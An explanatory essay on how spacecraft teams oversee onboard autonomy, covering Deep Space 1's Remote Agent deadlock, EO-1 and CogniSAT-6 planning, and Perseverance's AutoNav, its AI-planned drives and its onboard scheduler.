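The project also restricted what the software could do. Remote Agent controlled only some of the probe's equipment and could turn the probe only in ways that kept its solar panels facing the Sun. A single command from the ground or from the ordinary fault protection would shut Remote Agent down. The developers set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly earlier than fault protection did. If it failed to fix a problem quickly, fault protection would end the experiment and take over.

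The team could not test every possible plan, because in the two-day scenario it finally chose, Remote Agent might have to replan at any of 172,800 seconds. The team identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. The tests revealed two new bugs. They also suggested that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team wrote procedures for that case.

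Most tests ran on fast, simplified simulators. On one of the most realistic test systems, the team managed ten tests in four weeks. The team therefore had no time to retest the whole system after each late correction, which made such corrections risky. From January 1999, a board of senior team members voted on every proposed change to the software. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. The team often left a known bug in place and changed the scenario so that the bug would not matter.

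### The deadlock

The developers had planned to start with a 12-hour trial, in which Remote Agent would carry out a plan made on the ground. On 6 May, before the experiment began, a fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode. Recovery took about a week, and the project needed another week to prepare for an asteroid flyby in July. The project therefore skipped the trial and began with the two-day test of full autonomy.

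Bernard and colleagues take this as a sign of the project's confidence. Skipping the trial also removed the only stage of the flight in which people could have checked the whole plan before sending it. But the trial might not have exposed the bug that appeared later, because it would have used neither the onboard planner nor the ion engine.

Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May. Almost immediately, a graph of the planner's progress showed it abandoning partial plans and trying again far more often than in a rehearsal the day before, though it still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the spacecraft and the test system had different files of target asteroids. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, reasonably presents the planner's success as evidence of its robustness. But the rehearsal had also tested a slightly different problem from the one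 in flight, which the team could have discovered beforehand by comparing the two files.

The engineers then fed Remote Agent false readings to make the camera appear stuck on. It tried several times to switch the camera off, then made a new plan that allowed for the camera's extra power use. It took the navigation pictures and started the ion engine.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not ordered the engine to stop. Telemetry showed that the software was still running and the spacecraft was healthy. An alarm that only checked whether the software was running would have missed the problem. The team noticed because they knew what the software should have done by then.

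Part of the executive had deadlocked. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how. Two processes, here called A and B, ran at the same time and exchanged signals. A running total recorded the signals sent to A, and A kept its own count of those it had already handled. Before going to sleep, A compared the two numbers to see whether it had missed anything. The deadlock took four steps:

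1. A compares the numbers, finds that they match and decides to sleep.
2. Before A is asleep, B sends a signal. The total goes up by one, but A has already finished checking.
3. A goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has already come and gone.
4. B waits for a signal that A will send only after it wakes.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. The fix is to make the comparison and the start of the wait a single step that nothing can interrupt.

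The signal had to arrive in the brief gap between A's check and its sleep, which had not happened once in thousands of runs on the ground. A technique called model checking works through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the program, whereas more test runs would only have sampled more timings by chance. Havelund and colleagues had used model checking on another part of the executive in 1997 and found five errors, one of them with exactly the same pattern. But they were evaluating the technique, and programmers did not write the code that failed in flight until after the study had ended.

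After the failure, the group tried to find the bug over a weekend without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modeled those lines, and the model checker found the deadlock. The group's memory of the 1997 error helped a great deal, so the result was partly due to the readers' experience. The method was also labor-intensive. In 1997, modeling just one part of the executive had taken about 12 person-weeks.

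### A known bug or a barely tested patch

Radio signals took about 13.5 minutes to travel to Deep Space 1 and back, but the probe was in no danger, so the operations team had time to think. According to Rayman, the team avoided any action that might destroy evidence and first sent commands to learn more about the software's state. Some of the replies helped explain the fault.

The team ended the experiment late on Tuesday afternoon. A back-up command that Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine turned the engine off. This precaution was useful because the command still worked after the part of the software that issued commands had stopped.

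By then, Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives. The developers identified the bug the same day and wrote a patch. Overnight they designed and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. On Wednesday the project managers approved the new scenario but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

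That estimate relied on the same ground tests that had failed to reveal the bug, which appeared within a day in flight, so the managers probably had less reason for confidence than they thought. Refusing the patch was still sensible, because another deadlock would have interrupted an experiment they could end with one command, whereas a faulty patch might have caused a problem nobody had prepared for.

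A different fault appeared during the six-hour test on Friday 21 May. A message about the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, whose record of the engine's state was wrong from then on. The error was harmless, and the experiment met its remaining objectives. One ground display had a similar weakness. It tracked the plan using reports of individual events, so it showed the wrong status when some reports went missing. Regular updates of the full state would have corrected both errors.

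Bernard and colleagues describe writing the goals as a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform. They also report that the developers had no good way to predict how the software would behave in new situations or to define the limits within which it would act correctly, information that anyone asked to approve its use would want.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) presented the test as proof that AI could operate a distant spacecraft. Ron Garret, an engineer who had worked on the software, calls the experiment a technological success but "a political disaster" that did not lead to further autonomous missions in the summary of his talk *The Remote Agent Experiment* (2012). He notes that no other interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control by 2012. In Earth orbit, however, NASA had been using an onboard planner for years.

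### Earth Observing-1

JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* lists three kinds of software that the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment put on EO-1: image analysis, a planner called CASPER and a program that carried out the plans. JPL gives limited downlink capacity as one reason for the project. A satellite can take more pictures than it can send, and many of them show nothing of interest.

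*Safe Agents in Space* uses Mount Etna as an example. The ground sends a list of targets, and CASPER schedules pictures of them. After EO-1 photographs Etna in infrared light, the onboard software looks for fresh lava. If it finds some, it creates a new goal to keep watching the volcano. If it finds none, the satellite does not send the picture down. CASPER can then change the schedule without human approval, according to *Realtime Decision Making on EO-1 Using Onboard Science Analysis* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2004).

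People therefore chose the targets and defined what counted as interesting, but did not approve each new observation. Scientists will notice if the software reports lava where there is none, because they see the picture, but they can easily miss a real eruption that the software fails to detect, because that picture never reaches them. Operators can check for missed eruptions by having the satellite return a sample of the pictures it would normally discard.

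JPL handed over control gradually. *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues) dates the software's first flights to 2003, while the validation report counts its operation from January 2004. Later that year, Rabideau, Chien and colleagues (2004) still described EO-1 as moving from conventional to autonomous operations. The planner, CASPER, was not entirely new to operations, since it shared its core with a planner that JPL used on the ground (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004, *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*). JPL later took a similarly gradual approach with the Perseverance rover, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025).

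An automatic planner on the ground prepared schedules that CASPER could revise in flight. Together, the two planners eventually handled all of EO-1's activities except orbital manoeuvres. An error in an observation schedule usually means losing some pictures, but a bad manoeuvre uses up fuel and may leave the satellite in the wrong orbit.

Separate layers of onboard software also allow more than one check on the same hazard. For example, if an instrument overheats when left on too long, the planner can pair every command to switch it on with one to switch it off, the program that carries out the plan can time how long it has been on, and the satellite's fault protection can shut it down if both fail. The checks can all fail together if they depend on the same wrong value, as Hitomi's did.

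The new software also made EO-1 cheaper to run. About a year after it entered use, Steve Chien of JPL said in the Space.com article *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow* that annual mission costs had fallen from $3.6 million to $1.6 million. He thought the savings had probably helped the mission win an extension to October 2007. Much of the reduction was probably in staff time, since Rabideau and colleagues describe mission operations as extremely labour-intensive. But the figures come from one of the software's developers, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the saving was due to the software.

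EO-1's software was in regular use for about 13 years, until NASA retired the satellite in March 2017, while Remote Agent ran for only a few days. EO-1 is therefore better evidence that a team can work with an onboard planner for years, although it was in Earth orbit and its planner mostly decided which pictures to take.

### Dynamic Targeting and FAME

EO-1 analysed an image and planned another for a later pass, whereas JPL's Dynamic Targeting does this within a single pass. *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which the satellite collects data about the area ahead, analyses it on board and re-aims its main sensor before it gets there. The British company Open Cosmos built and operates CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite with an AI processor from the Irish company Ubotica. The satellite has no separate forward-looking camera,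 so it has to tilt its only camera forward and then back.

The first use was to avoid clouds, which spoil many pictures of the ground. A satellite at an altitude of 500 kilometres passes over a point 45 degrees ahead in about 74 seconds, and a point 50 degrees ahead in about 90 seconds. In that time it must take the first picture, find the clouds, choose a clear target and turn towards it. Even if a ground station were in view, a person would have little chance to receive the picture, judge it and send back a decision in time.

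In July 2025 the satellite did all of this without any input from the ground, according to *AI system helps satellites make their own decisions*. That describes only the pass itself, since people had already chosen the task, trained and tested the software, and given it permission to point the camera. They could also study the results afterwards and change the software before another pass. This oversight seems enough for cloud avoidance, because a bad choice would probably waste only one picture. It would be a weaker safeguard if the software could also fire thrusters.

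JPL's next project, Federated Autonomous Measurement (FAME), extends the idea to groups of satellites. A satellite that spots something could request a closer look from another one behind it. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) gives later that year as the expected start of the test. Chien's talk dates the first flights to autumn 2024 and describes plans for a three-year project with up to 50 participating platforms. JPL has also described a year-long demonstration in 2026–2027. The accounts published so far cover the plans and early flights but include no results from the full group.

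FAME changes what operators have to approve, because a request for a new observation may come from another organisation's satellite, whereas on EO-1 it came from the satellite's own pictures or from the ground. Operators could still decide in advance which partners may send requests, how urgent a request must be to displace other work, and how much power and memory it may use. If they insisted on approving each request, the satellite receiving it would often have passed the target before they answered. With 50 platforms sending requests to each other, operators would also have to rely more on software to flag decisions for review, as the operators of much larger satellite fleets already do.

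## Perseverance's drives: daily review, self-driving and AI-written routes

A bad driving decision on Mars can strand a rover, whereas a bad decision by EO-1's planner usually lost only a few pictures. The rover Spirit sank into soft sand in 2009 and never got out. Even so, NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021, does most of its own steering. Its team at JPL chooses the destinations, limits how the rover may reach them and checks the commands before sending them. In December 2025 the team also tested two routes that an AI model on Earth had written.

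Operators cannot steer the rover in real time. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives its average self-driving speed as about 93 metres an hour. If a signal takes 20 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, the rover will go 31 metres before anyone can learn that its wheels are slipping, and another 31 metres before an order to stop can arrive, even with an open radio link and an instant reply. The team therefore has to decide beforehand what should end a drive.

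### From telemetry to approved commands

Each planning shift starts with the results of the last plan. Verma, Maimone and colleagues describe two groups of engineers in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*. Downlink engineers study the telemetry to see what the rover did and what condition it is in, and uplink engineers prepare the next commands. Engineers called rover planners plan the drives and the movements of the robotic arm, and each of them must qualify in both jobs.

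If a drive stops ten metres short of a rock that geologists want to study, the downlink engineers work out why and locate the rover. Scientists and engineers then decide together whether to finish the approach or do something else. Rover planners write the drive commands while other teams write commands for the cameras and instruments. The teams combine the commands, simulate the result, check it against the flight rules and submit it for approval. On nearly every sol, the robotics team alone contributes hundreds or thousands of commands.

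Chan, Kim and colleagues watched this work for five sols, about two years after it began (*Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, 2026). The operators sat in adjacent rooms. One group planned the next set of commands, and another looked five planning cycles ahead. They met to settle the main decisions, then split up to work out the details. Some operators mediated between geologists who wanted to reach a particular rock and engineers who worried about the rover's safety.

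The researchers sorted 585 pieces of behaviour into types. The largest group, at 39%, kept everyone moving towards a decision on time, and it included asking a colleague to confirm that a change had been made correctly. Hitomi's operators missed this kind of check when one of them asked for a simulation and nobody confirmed that it had run. The five sols of conversation show that much of the review happens in talk that no checklist records, but they cannot show how many errors such questions catch.

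### Eight hundred flight rules and a five-hour shift

When Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity landed, each had two teams per planning cycle, working 16 hours between them. By 2020, one team could plan for Curiosity in seven hours. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that Perseverance was supposed to start with one team and a five-hour shift, because the mission could not otherwise meet its science goals. It also lacked the staff and training for a 16-hour day. Four months before landing, the team still needed more than two hours just to bundle a set of commands for transmission, and had to repeat the step after every revision.

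The mission had about 800 flight rules. At landing, software checked about 60 of them, and Hazelrig and colleagues describe the rest of the process as heavily manual, with each team doing its own checks. One person would have needed more than six hours to check the other 740, even at 30 seconds per rule, but the teams shared the work and many rules do not apply on a given day. A rule about drilling, for example, is irrelevant if the rover will only drive, but people still had to recognise which rules applied.

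When a plan breaks a rule, the team can change the plan or request a waiver, which is recorded permission to break the rule in that case. Waivers are useful because rules written before landing cannot cover every situation. For each waiver, someone must judge whether breaking the rule could damage the rover or would only waste a day.

The team faced a similar judgement in March 2025, when it wanted to grind the surface of a rock called Great Mountain. Maimone and colleagues report that the rock was more uneven than the drill-placement guidelines allowed, but the scientists wanted it badly enough that the team went ahead. The drill slipped and the attempt failed. Four months later the team accepted a similar risk with a smaller rock, after deciding that a slip would interrupt the work without harming the hardware. That rock slid during drilling, but the team got a usable surface.

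Hazelrig and colleagues give no later count of the rules that software checks, so the current number is unclear, but they describe several tools that have taken over parts of the work. Copilot, a planning program, enforces constraints and estimates power use while people build the plan. RuleCheck helps the team process waivers and report how it has dealt with each rule. Other software simulates the whole set of commands and generates reports for reviewers. Automation for the science instruments remains limited.

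Counting automated checks would understate this progress, because if Copilot prevents people from scheduling two incompatible activities together, nobody has to find the conflict later. However, an error in Copilot's model of the rover could get into every plan.

By March 2025 the team needed just under six hours on average to plan a sol, about an hour less than in October 2023, when an onboard planner began to schedule the rover's activities. Planning was much faster than for the early Mars rovers, but apparently still took longer than the five hours planned for landing day.

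### How AutoNav drives

Rover planners mark a route with a series of waypoints. Perseverance can drive itself between waypoints using software called AutoNav. AutoNav takes pairs of pictures of the ground ahead, calculates distances from the differences between them and builds a three-dimensional map. It compares possible paths across the map, chooses a safe one towards the next waypoint and repeats the process as the rover moves. A second computer processes the images, so the rover can keep driving while each map is made. Earlier rovers had to stop and wait.

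AutoNav lets the rover drive over ground that people have not yet examined closely, so reviewers approve the waypoints and a set of limits instead of the exact path.

| Limit | What planners set | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-out zones | Areas the rover must not enter | AutoNav plans a path around them |
| Tilt, suspension and heading | The largest or smallest angles allowed on this drive | The drive stops if the rover goes beyond them |
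| Slip | How much wheel movement may be lost, both in one measurement and on average | The drive stops if either value is too high |
| Cutoff time | The latest time at which the rover may still be driving | The drive ends so that later activities and contacts can go ahead |
| Battery charge | The lowest charge allowed during the plan, and the charge left at the end | Limits how much driving fits into the plan |

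Keep-out zones are useful because AutoNav assesses the ground by its shape. It can detect a boulder or a steep slope, but it may classify a smooth patch of loose sand as safe. A planner who recognises the sand in a picture can draw a zone around it.

Planners adjust the limits on tilt, suspension and heading for each drive after simulating it, and the rover aborts the drive if it reaches one. If the simulation predicts a maximum tilt of 12 degrees, for instance, they might set the limit at 15. At 15 degrees, the rover may be in no danger of tipping over, but the ground differs from what the planners expected, which is a good reason to stop. The limits therefore protect against errors in the planners' predictions as well as hazards on Mars. While the rover is moving, its software checks for dozens of faults eight times a second and for several others about once per metre.

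It is often normal for an AutoNav drive to stop. Verma and colleagues explain that planners expect the rover to keep driving until the drive's cutoff time, to cover as much ground as possible. Of the first 169 drives, 148 went as intended, 15 ended with an unexpected fault, and six never started because of problems unrelated to driving.

### When a drive reaches its limits

In 2022 Perseverance had to cross a sand ripple it had crossed four months earlier. Planners set the maximum slip at 60%, which allowed the rover to advance as little as four metres when its wheels turned far enough to cover ten. On sol 548, the rover measured slip of 65.5% and stopped 20 metres into a planned 200-metre drive.

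The team tried again on sol 551, with one of the rover's wheels already at the crest, and allowed slip of up to 90% in a single measurement. The average slip reached 78% over 1.5 metres and triggered the separate limit on average slip. The rover had made some progress, so the planners decided to continue rather than back away. They raised all the slip limits, and on sol 555 the rover crossed the ripple and drove 237 metres.

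Each stop gave the planners new measurements and pictures, and some of them had years of experience with earlier rovers in sand. This counts against the criticism that the team simply loosened a safety limit until it no longer got in the way. The limits stopped the rover while it could still move so that people could decide what to do next, and the outcome then depended on their judgment.

Planners sometimes have to replace a protection altogether. Perseverance measures its real progress by comparing successive pictures. This method, called visual odometry, needs visible features to track. In late 2024 the rover reached ground so featureless that the method kept failing, and two drives ended early. For the next drive, the planners switched off the usual response to these failures and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They relied on a design specification that the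 rover could free itself even after 20 metres of wheel movement without progress. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to dig itself in. The drive succeeded, but a similar change in loose sand could have been a serious mistake.

Limits that are too strict also cause problems. AutoNav's maximum tilt was initially 16 degrees, based on a Curiosity test rover's poor driving on pure sand. That was enough for nearly all driving on the crater floor, but in March 2024 the rover entered rougher ground where AutoNav often found no acceptable path. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission* that people planned the drives themselves for two months, and only as far as they could see in the latest pictures. These 35 drives averaged 43 metres per sol, compared with 130 for AutoNav drives.

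Engineers then revised AutoNav's settings and software. They tested changes, such as a higher tilt limit, in many simulated drives with varied conditions. Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, gives the limit as 24 degrees and says the team has reduced the required clearance under the rover's belly to 20 centimetres.

The new software reached Mars in August 2025, before the team had finished testing it. Engineers had removed motors from the full-size test rover on Earth for a separate study of how long they would last. For a time the test rover could not drive at all, and later engineers tested the software on it with its middle wheels rolling freely. The project allowed the update on condition that new driving features stayed off until they had passed their tests. Releasing the features in stages made up for the incomplete test rover but delayed some of them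 by months.

### What "90% autonomous" counts

The best-known figures for Perseverance's self-driving come from a 2023 paper by Verma and colleagues. By October 2022, the rover's software had evaluated the ground for 88% of the 13.2 kilometres driven. The 88% includes about 1.5 kilometres on which the rover mapped the terrain but followed the path sent from Earth regardless of what the map showed. AutoNav steered for 76% of the total distance.

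| How the rover drove | Share of distance to October 2022 | Share of distance to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Steered around hazards with AutoNav | 76% | 75% |
| Followed the path from Earth, but would stop at a mapped hazard | 1% | 1% |
| Followed the path from Earth and mapped the ground without acting on the map | 11% | 15% |
| Followed the path from Earth without mapping | 12% | 9% |

In their later paper, Verma and colleagues count the first three rows as autonomous, which gives 91% by September 2024. By December 2025 the rover had driven more than 42 kilometres, and Maimone and colleagues put the autonomous share at over 90%. That share had risen slightly because the rover mapped more of its human-directed drives. The share it steered for itself, using AutoNav, was still 75%. Earlier NASA rovers drove only 7% of their total distance autonomously.

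In October 2026 Perseverance passed Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world, with a total of 45.2 kilometres. Geo News' *Nasa's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* (2026) quotes the project manager, Steven Lee, as saying that 90% of its drives are autonomous, and describes them as having no human intervention. This description is true only between the start and end of a drive. NASA specialists choose the waypoints, according to Popular Science's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record*.

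The 2023 paper also gives a figure of 699.9 metres driven "with no human review". People planned and checked this drive before it began, but it lasted three sols, and the rover started the second and third without anyone on Earth confirming where it had ended up the day before. In June 2025 the rover covered 411.7 metres in one sol, compared with a record of about 320 metres at the time of the 2023 figures. The drive took 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), and AutoNav steered for all but about nine metres.

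Confirming the rover's position is useful because small errors in its estimate add up as it drives. If the estimate is off by five metres, the rover will also put a keep-out zone five metres away from the real sand. In February 2026 Perseverance corrected its position on Mars for the first time by matching its own pictures to a stored orbital map. The processor that does this has faulty memory, so the rover runs the calculation more than once and accepts the result only if two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On that occasion the first attempt failed and the next two gave identical answers.

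This should allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan. It automates one of the team's daily checks, confirming the rover's position, but people may notice other problems while doing that check. A team that does it less often will need another occasion to inspect the wheels and the ground.

### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

AutoNav does part of the driving, but planners on Earth still have to choose the waypoints. In December 2025, JPL tested whether Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic that can analyse both images and text, could do that job. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* both describe the test.

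The engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. To plan the route, they gave it pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, and slopes calculated from elevation maps. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a path from ten-metre segments. It then criticised its own route and suggested revisions. It wrote the final commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that NASA developed for earlier Mars rovers.

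JPL's engineers ran the commands through a ground simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables, and they reviewed the route. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres in two and a half hours on 10 December. JPL's animation of the second drive includes alternative paths the rover considered, so AutoNav seems to have been choosing the exact path between Claude's waypoints.

The drivers made changes to the route that Anthropic describes as minor. One was in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit, and the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely.

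The introduction to JPL's account describes a safe route created "without the input of human route planners". This may refer only to Claude's first version of the route. If it describes the route the team sent to Mars, it conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which rover drivers supplied experience beforehand and corrections afterwards. Anthropic's account of the corrections is probably right, because the company had little reason to invent corrections to its own product's work.

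The two accounts also differ on what Claude saw. JPL writes that Claude used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, whereas Anthropic says it had no ground-level pictures. The correction at the ripples supports Anthropic on this too. It also suggests that giving the model the rover's own pictures would be a simple improvement. Claude could not have made up for their absence by reviewing its own route, because it had only the same orbital view.

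The two successful drives are encouraging but weak evidence about how good the routes were. Ordinary drives succeeded 88% of the time in the rover's first year and a half, and at that rate two drives would both succeed 77% of the time. A planner whose routes failed one time in three would still complete both drives 44% of the time. The drivers' changes and AutoNav may also have prevented problems the original routes would have caused. A better test would have people and the model plan many routes over the same ground, then compare the hazards each missed.

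Anthropic, which develops Claude, also reports that the engineers estimate using it this way will halve route-planning time. No published measurements support this forecast, and route planning is only one part of the shift. If it took two hours, halving it would save at most one hour, and would save nothing if the rest of the team was still waiting for the instrument commands.

### What the simulation could reveal

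JPL calls the simulator a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and Anthropic describes it as a simulation in daily use. Neither names it, but it was probably SSIM, which runs a copy of the rover's flight software on the ground and which Hazelrig and colleagues describe as the tool for validating complete sets of commands. JPL says the simulator was used to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software, which is what SSIM is for. The rover planners might have used RSVP, their own program for writing and visualising drives, to study the route.

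A simulator that runs the flight software can catch commands that conflict or that the rover would reject, and can show a drive running past its cutoff time. With a terrain map, it can also predict the rover's position and tilt along the route. Anthropic emphasises this use, saying the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards.

Those predictions depend on the accuracy of the map. HiRISE pictures show details down to about 25 centimetres at best, so a smaller rock may not appear. If Claude and the simulator both used an orbital map that was missing a ripple, checking 500,000 variables would not reveal it, because the simulated ground would not include it. The drivers found the problem at the ripples by looking at different evidence. Hitomi's upload had no independent check of this kind.

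Some hazards do not show up in images. In 2023, Perseverance's steering motors stalled against rocks that were mostly buried and held firmly in place, which its team compared to icebergs. In autumn 2024, the team planned a climb up a slope that looked easy and resembled ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. The soil was much looser than it looked, and several drives stopped because the rover slipped. After driving across the slope and backwards, the rover eventually got up over rockier ground to the north.

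Experienced people planned all of those drives, so there is no reason to expect an AI model with the same pictures to foresee problems better. The slip limits and motor protection stopped the rover, and they would do the same on an AI-written route, provided that people still set them. If a model both chose the route and proposed the limits, one misjudgement about the soil could make the route too risky and the limits too loose.

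### Does reviewing a route take less skill than drawing one?

Reviewing a route should in some ways be easier than drawing one. The reviewer examines a single path instead of searching among many for a good one. Software can measure the path's slopes and estimate how long the drive will take. A reviewer can also reject a route over a single unacceptable hazard without having to think of a better route.

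The correction at the ripples suggests that reviewing a route still took much of the skill needed to plan one. The drivers had to know that ripples can be hard to judge in orbital pictures, look for a better view and recognise that the route ran too close to the ripples. A novice could not have seen from the route itself that this check was needed. The drivers also had to decide how to change the route, which is route planning on a smaller scale.

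A route made of short segments may take more work to review. JPL says that human planners usually place waypoints up to 100 metres apart, so they might need only two between the start and end of a 246-metre drive. The same drive divided into ten-metre segments has about 25. If each segment ends in a waypoint, the reviewer has many more points to check, and AutoNav has less room to choose its own path between them. Closely spaced waypoints might be safer where the model's terrain analysis is accurate, but riskier where it is not.

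Drawing routes is also how people learn to review them. A planner who has watched their own route fail on loose soil knows better what to look for in someone else's. A team that trained fewer people to draw routes would eventually have fewer who could judge them, though Anthropic presents less time spent on training as a benefit. The team might not notice the loss for a while, because experienced drivers would still be doing the reviews. It would matter sooner if the team had recently lost staff, or if reviewers came to expect the model to be right.

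To find out how much skill a review takes, JPL could give planners simulated routes, some with deliberate errors, and test whether those who plan drives regularly catch more errors than those who only review them. On some days, a planner could also sketch a route before seeing the model's version, which would keep the skill in use and provide an independent comparison. This would use up some of the time saved, but losing that time would be far less serious than getting the rover stuck.

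### After the demonstration

AI-written routes do not seem to have become part of normal operations in 2026. JPL called the December drives a demonstration. Maimone and colleagues discuss AutoNav and human planning at length in a paper that covers the same period, but they do not mention the December drives. In October 2026 Verma, the chief engineer for robotic operations at JPL, wrote that the team was still "exploring" the use of generative AI to guide AutoNav. It is unclear whether the team has sent any AI-written routes to Mars since the first two.

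## Perseverance's onboard planner: handing over the schedule in stages

For Perseverance's first two and a half years on Mars, AutoNav could choose the rover's path, but people on Earth set the start time of every drive and decided when the rover woke, warmed its motors and went back to sleep. An onboard planner has made these timing decisions since 5 October 2023. The team still chooses the activities and reviews each plan before the uplink, but the plan no longer contains a fixed timetable.

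JPL calls the onboard planner and its ground tools Simple Planner. The onboard planner manages the heaters and battery charge of a rover that Chien describes as one of a kind and worth billions of dollars, whereas EO-1's planner mostly chose which pictures to take.

### Fixed times and the margin they need

Earlier Mars rovers ran on a master sequence, which started each activity at a set time. Planners could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold the motors would be, so they allowed extra time for each activity. If an activity finished early, the rover stayed awake and waited for the next one. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities used an average of 28% fewer resources than planned.

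Perseverance uses more power when awake than its nuclear generator supplies, so it has to sleep during the day to recharge its battery. Half an hour of waiting awake can leave less energy for the next day's work.

The new plan file replaces most of the fixed times with conditions. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) shows the same part of a day written both ways.

| Activity | Start in the fixed sequence | Conditions in the plan file |
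|---|---|---|
| Remote science (pictures and measurements from a distance) | 11:54:30 | Between 11:30 and 13:30; expected to take 53 minutes; mast and camera must be warm |
| Drive | 13:12:34 | After remote science; motors must be warm; not during a radio pass with an orbiter |
| Pictures after the drive | 15:19:50 | After the drive; not at the same time as remote science |

Suppose remote science starts at 11:54 and takes only 40 minutes, ending at 12:34. Under the fixed sequence, the rover sits idle for 38 minutes until the drive begins at 13:12. With the planner, the onboard software detects that the rover is idle and checks whether the drive may start. Remote science has finished, no orbiter is passing and the battery has enough charge, but the motors are still cold. If they finish warming up at 12:45, the drive starts then, 27 minutes earlier than in the fixed sequence.

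If the drive has to end by 15:10 either way, the rover gains 27 minutes of driving, or about 42 metres at its average self-driving speed. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, reports actual gains that are typically tens of metres per drive and as high as 75 metres. If the destination is fixed, the rover can instead arrive early, take its pictures and go to sleep.

The planner also handles late-running activities better. In the fixed sequence, each activity has its own time margin and cannot use another's leftover time. The planner lets activities share margin, and can keep the rover awake a little longer if the battery allows. An activity that overruns its cutoff time still has to stop.

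### How the planner builds a schedule

One onboard program takes several seconds to build the schedule. Another carries it out, checking about once a second whether the next activity can start. It can bring an activity forward or delay it slightly without a new schedule.

The planner builds a new schedule after larger changes. It does this when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or has waited too long to start, and when an activity ends much earlier or later than expected. It also reschedules about once an hour while the rover is awake. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report 5 to 55 rounds of scheduling per sol, with an average of about 16.

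In each round, the planner takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it starts with the times the team has allowed and removes those that would break a limit, for example by drawing too much power at once. It then places the activity in one of the remaining slots. It never backtracks to move an activity it has already placed.

The planner doesn't backtrack, so it can miss a schedule that a person would find. Suppose a high-priority panorama could run at 11:00 or 14:00, and a lower-priority measurement with the same instrument could run only at 11:00. The planner puts the panorama at 11:00 and then has no room for the measurement. A planner that backtracked could move the panorama to 14:00 and fit both in.

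JPL accepted this weakness because the rover's main processor runs at only 133 MHz and about 90 software tasks share it. A search that kept revising earlier choices could take too long and delay other work, including the rover's navigation. The designers aimed to keep each round of scheduling under 30 seconds, and the average in the first year of use was six seconds.

The simpler method also makes the planner easier to oversee. Copilot, the planning program on the ground, uses the same basic algorithms, so the team can usually find a clash like the one above before the uplink. A tool called Crosscheck shows the steps that led to the schedule and why an activity did not fit. The team could then restrict the panorama to 14:00.

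### Heating, sleep and battery charge

Gaines describes heating as by far the most complicated part of the planner. Motors and instruments have to reach a safe temperature before use and stay warm while they work. Heating takes longer and uses more energy in the cold morning than in the afternoon, so the time and energy needed for a drive depend on when it starts. Two activities scheduled close together can share the heat if they use the same equipment.

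To reduce computation, the planner treats temperatures as constant within short intervals, which Parjan and Gaines put at ten minutes. As the start time approaches, the software compares the predicted temperatures with actual readings, and heats for longer if the equipment is colder than expected or for less time if it is warmer. It can heat some equipment while the main computer sleeps, but must keep the computer awake to heat the rest.

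Heating uses battery charge, so the planner starts with an onboard estimate of the charge and projects it forward through each period when the rover is awake or asleep. It rejects any start time that would take the charge below the minimum or leave too little for the next plan.

Two attempts to collect rock samples failed soon after the planner took over, on sols 942 and 947. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) report in *Simple Planner on Mars2020* that the planner shut the rover down after the failures instead of leaving it awake for the rest of the planned time. This saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge, so the team could try again on the next sol without spending a day recharging.

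### Too many possible days to test

Flexible timing makes the planner useful but much harder to test. A day with ten activities, each of which might end early, on time or late, can go 3^10, or 59,049, different ways, not counting failures or variations in temperature and battery charge. JPL's main software simulator runs at about eight times normal speed, so a single copy would take about 21 years to simulate all of those days in full.

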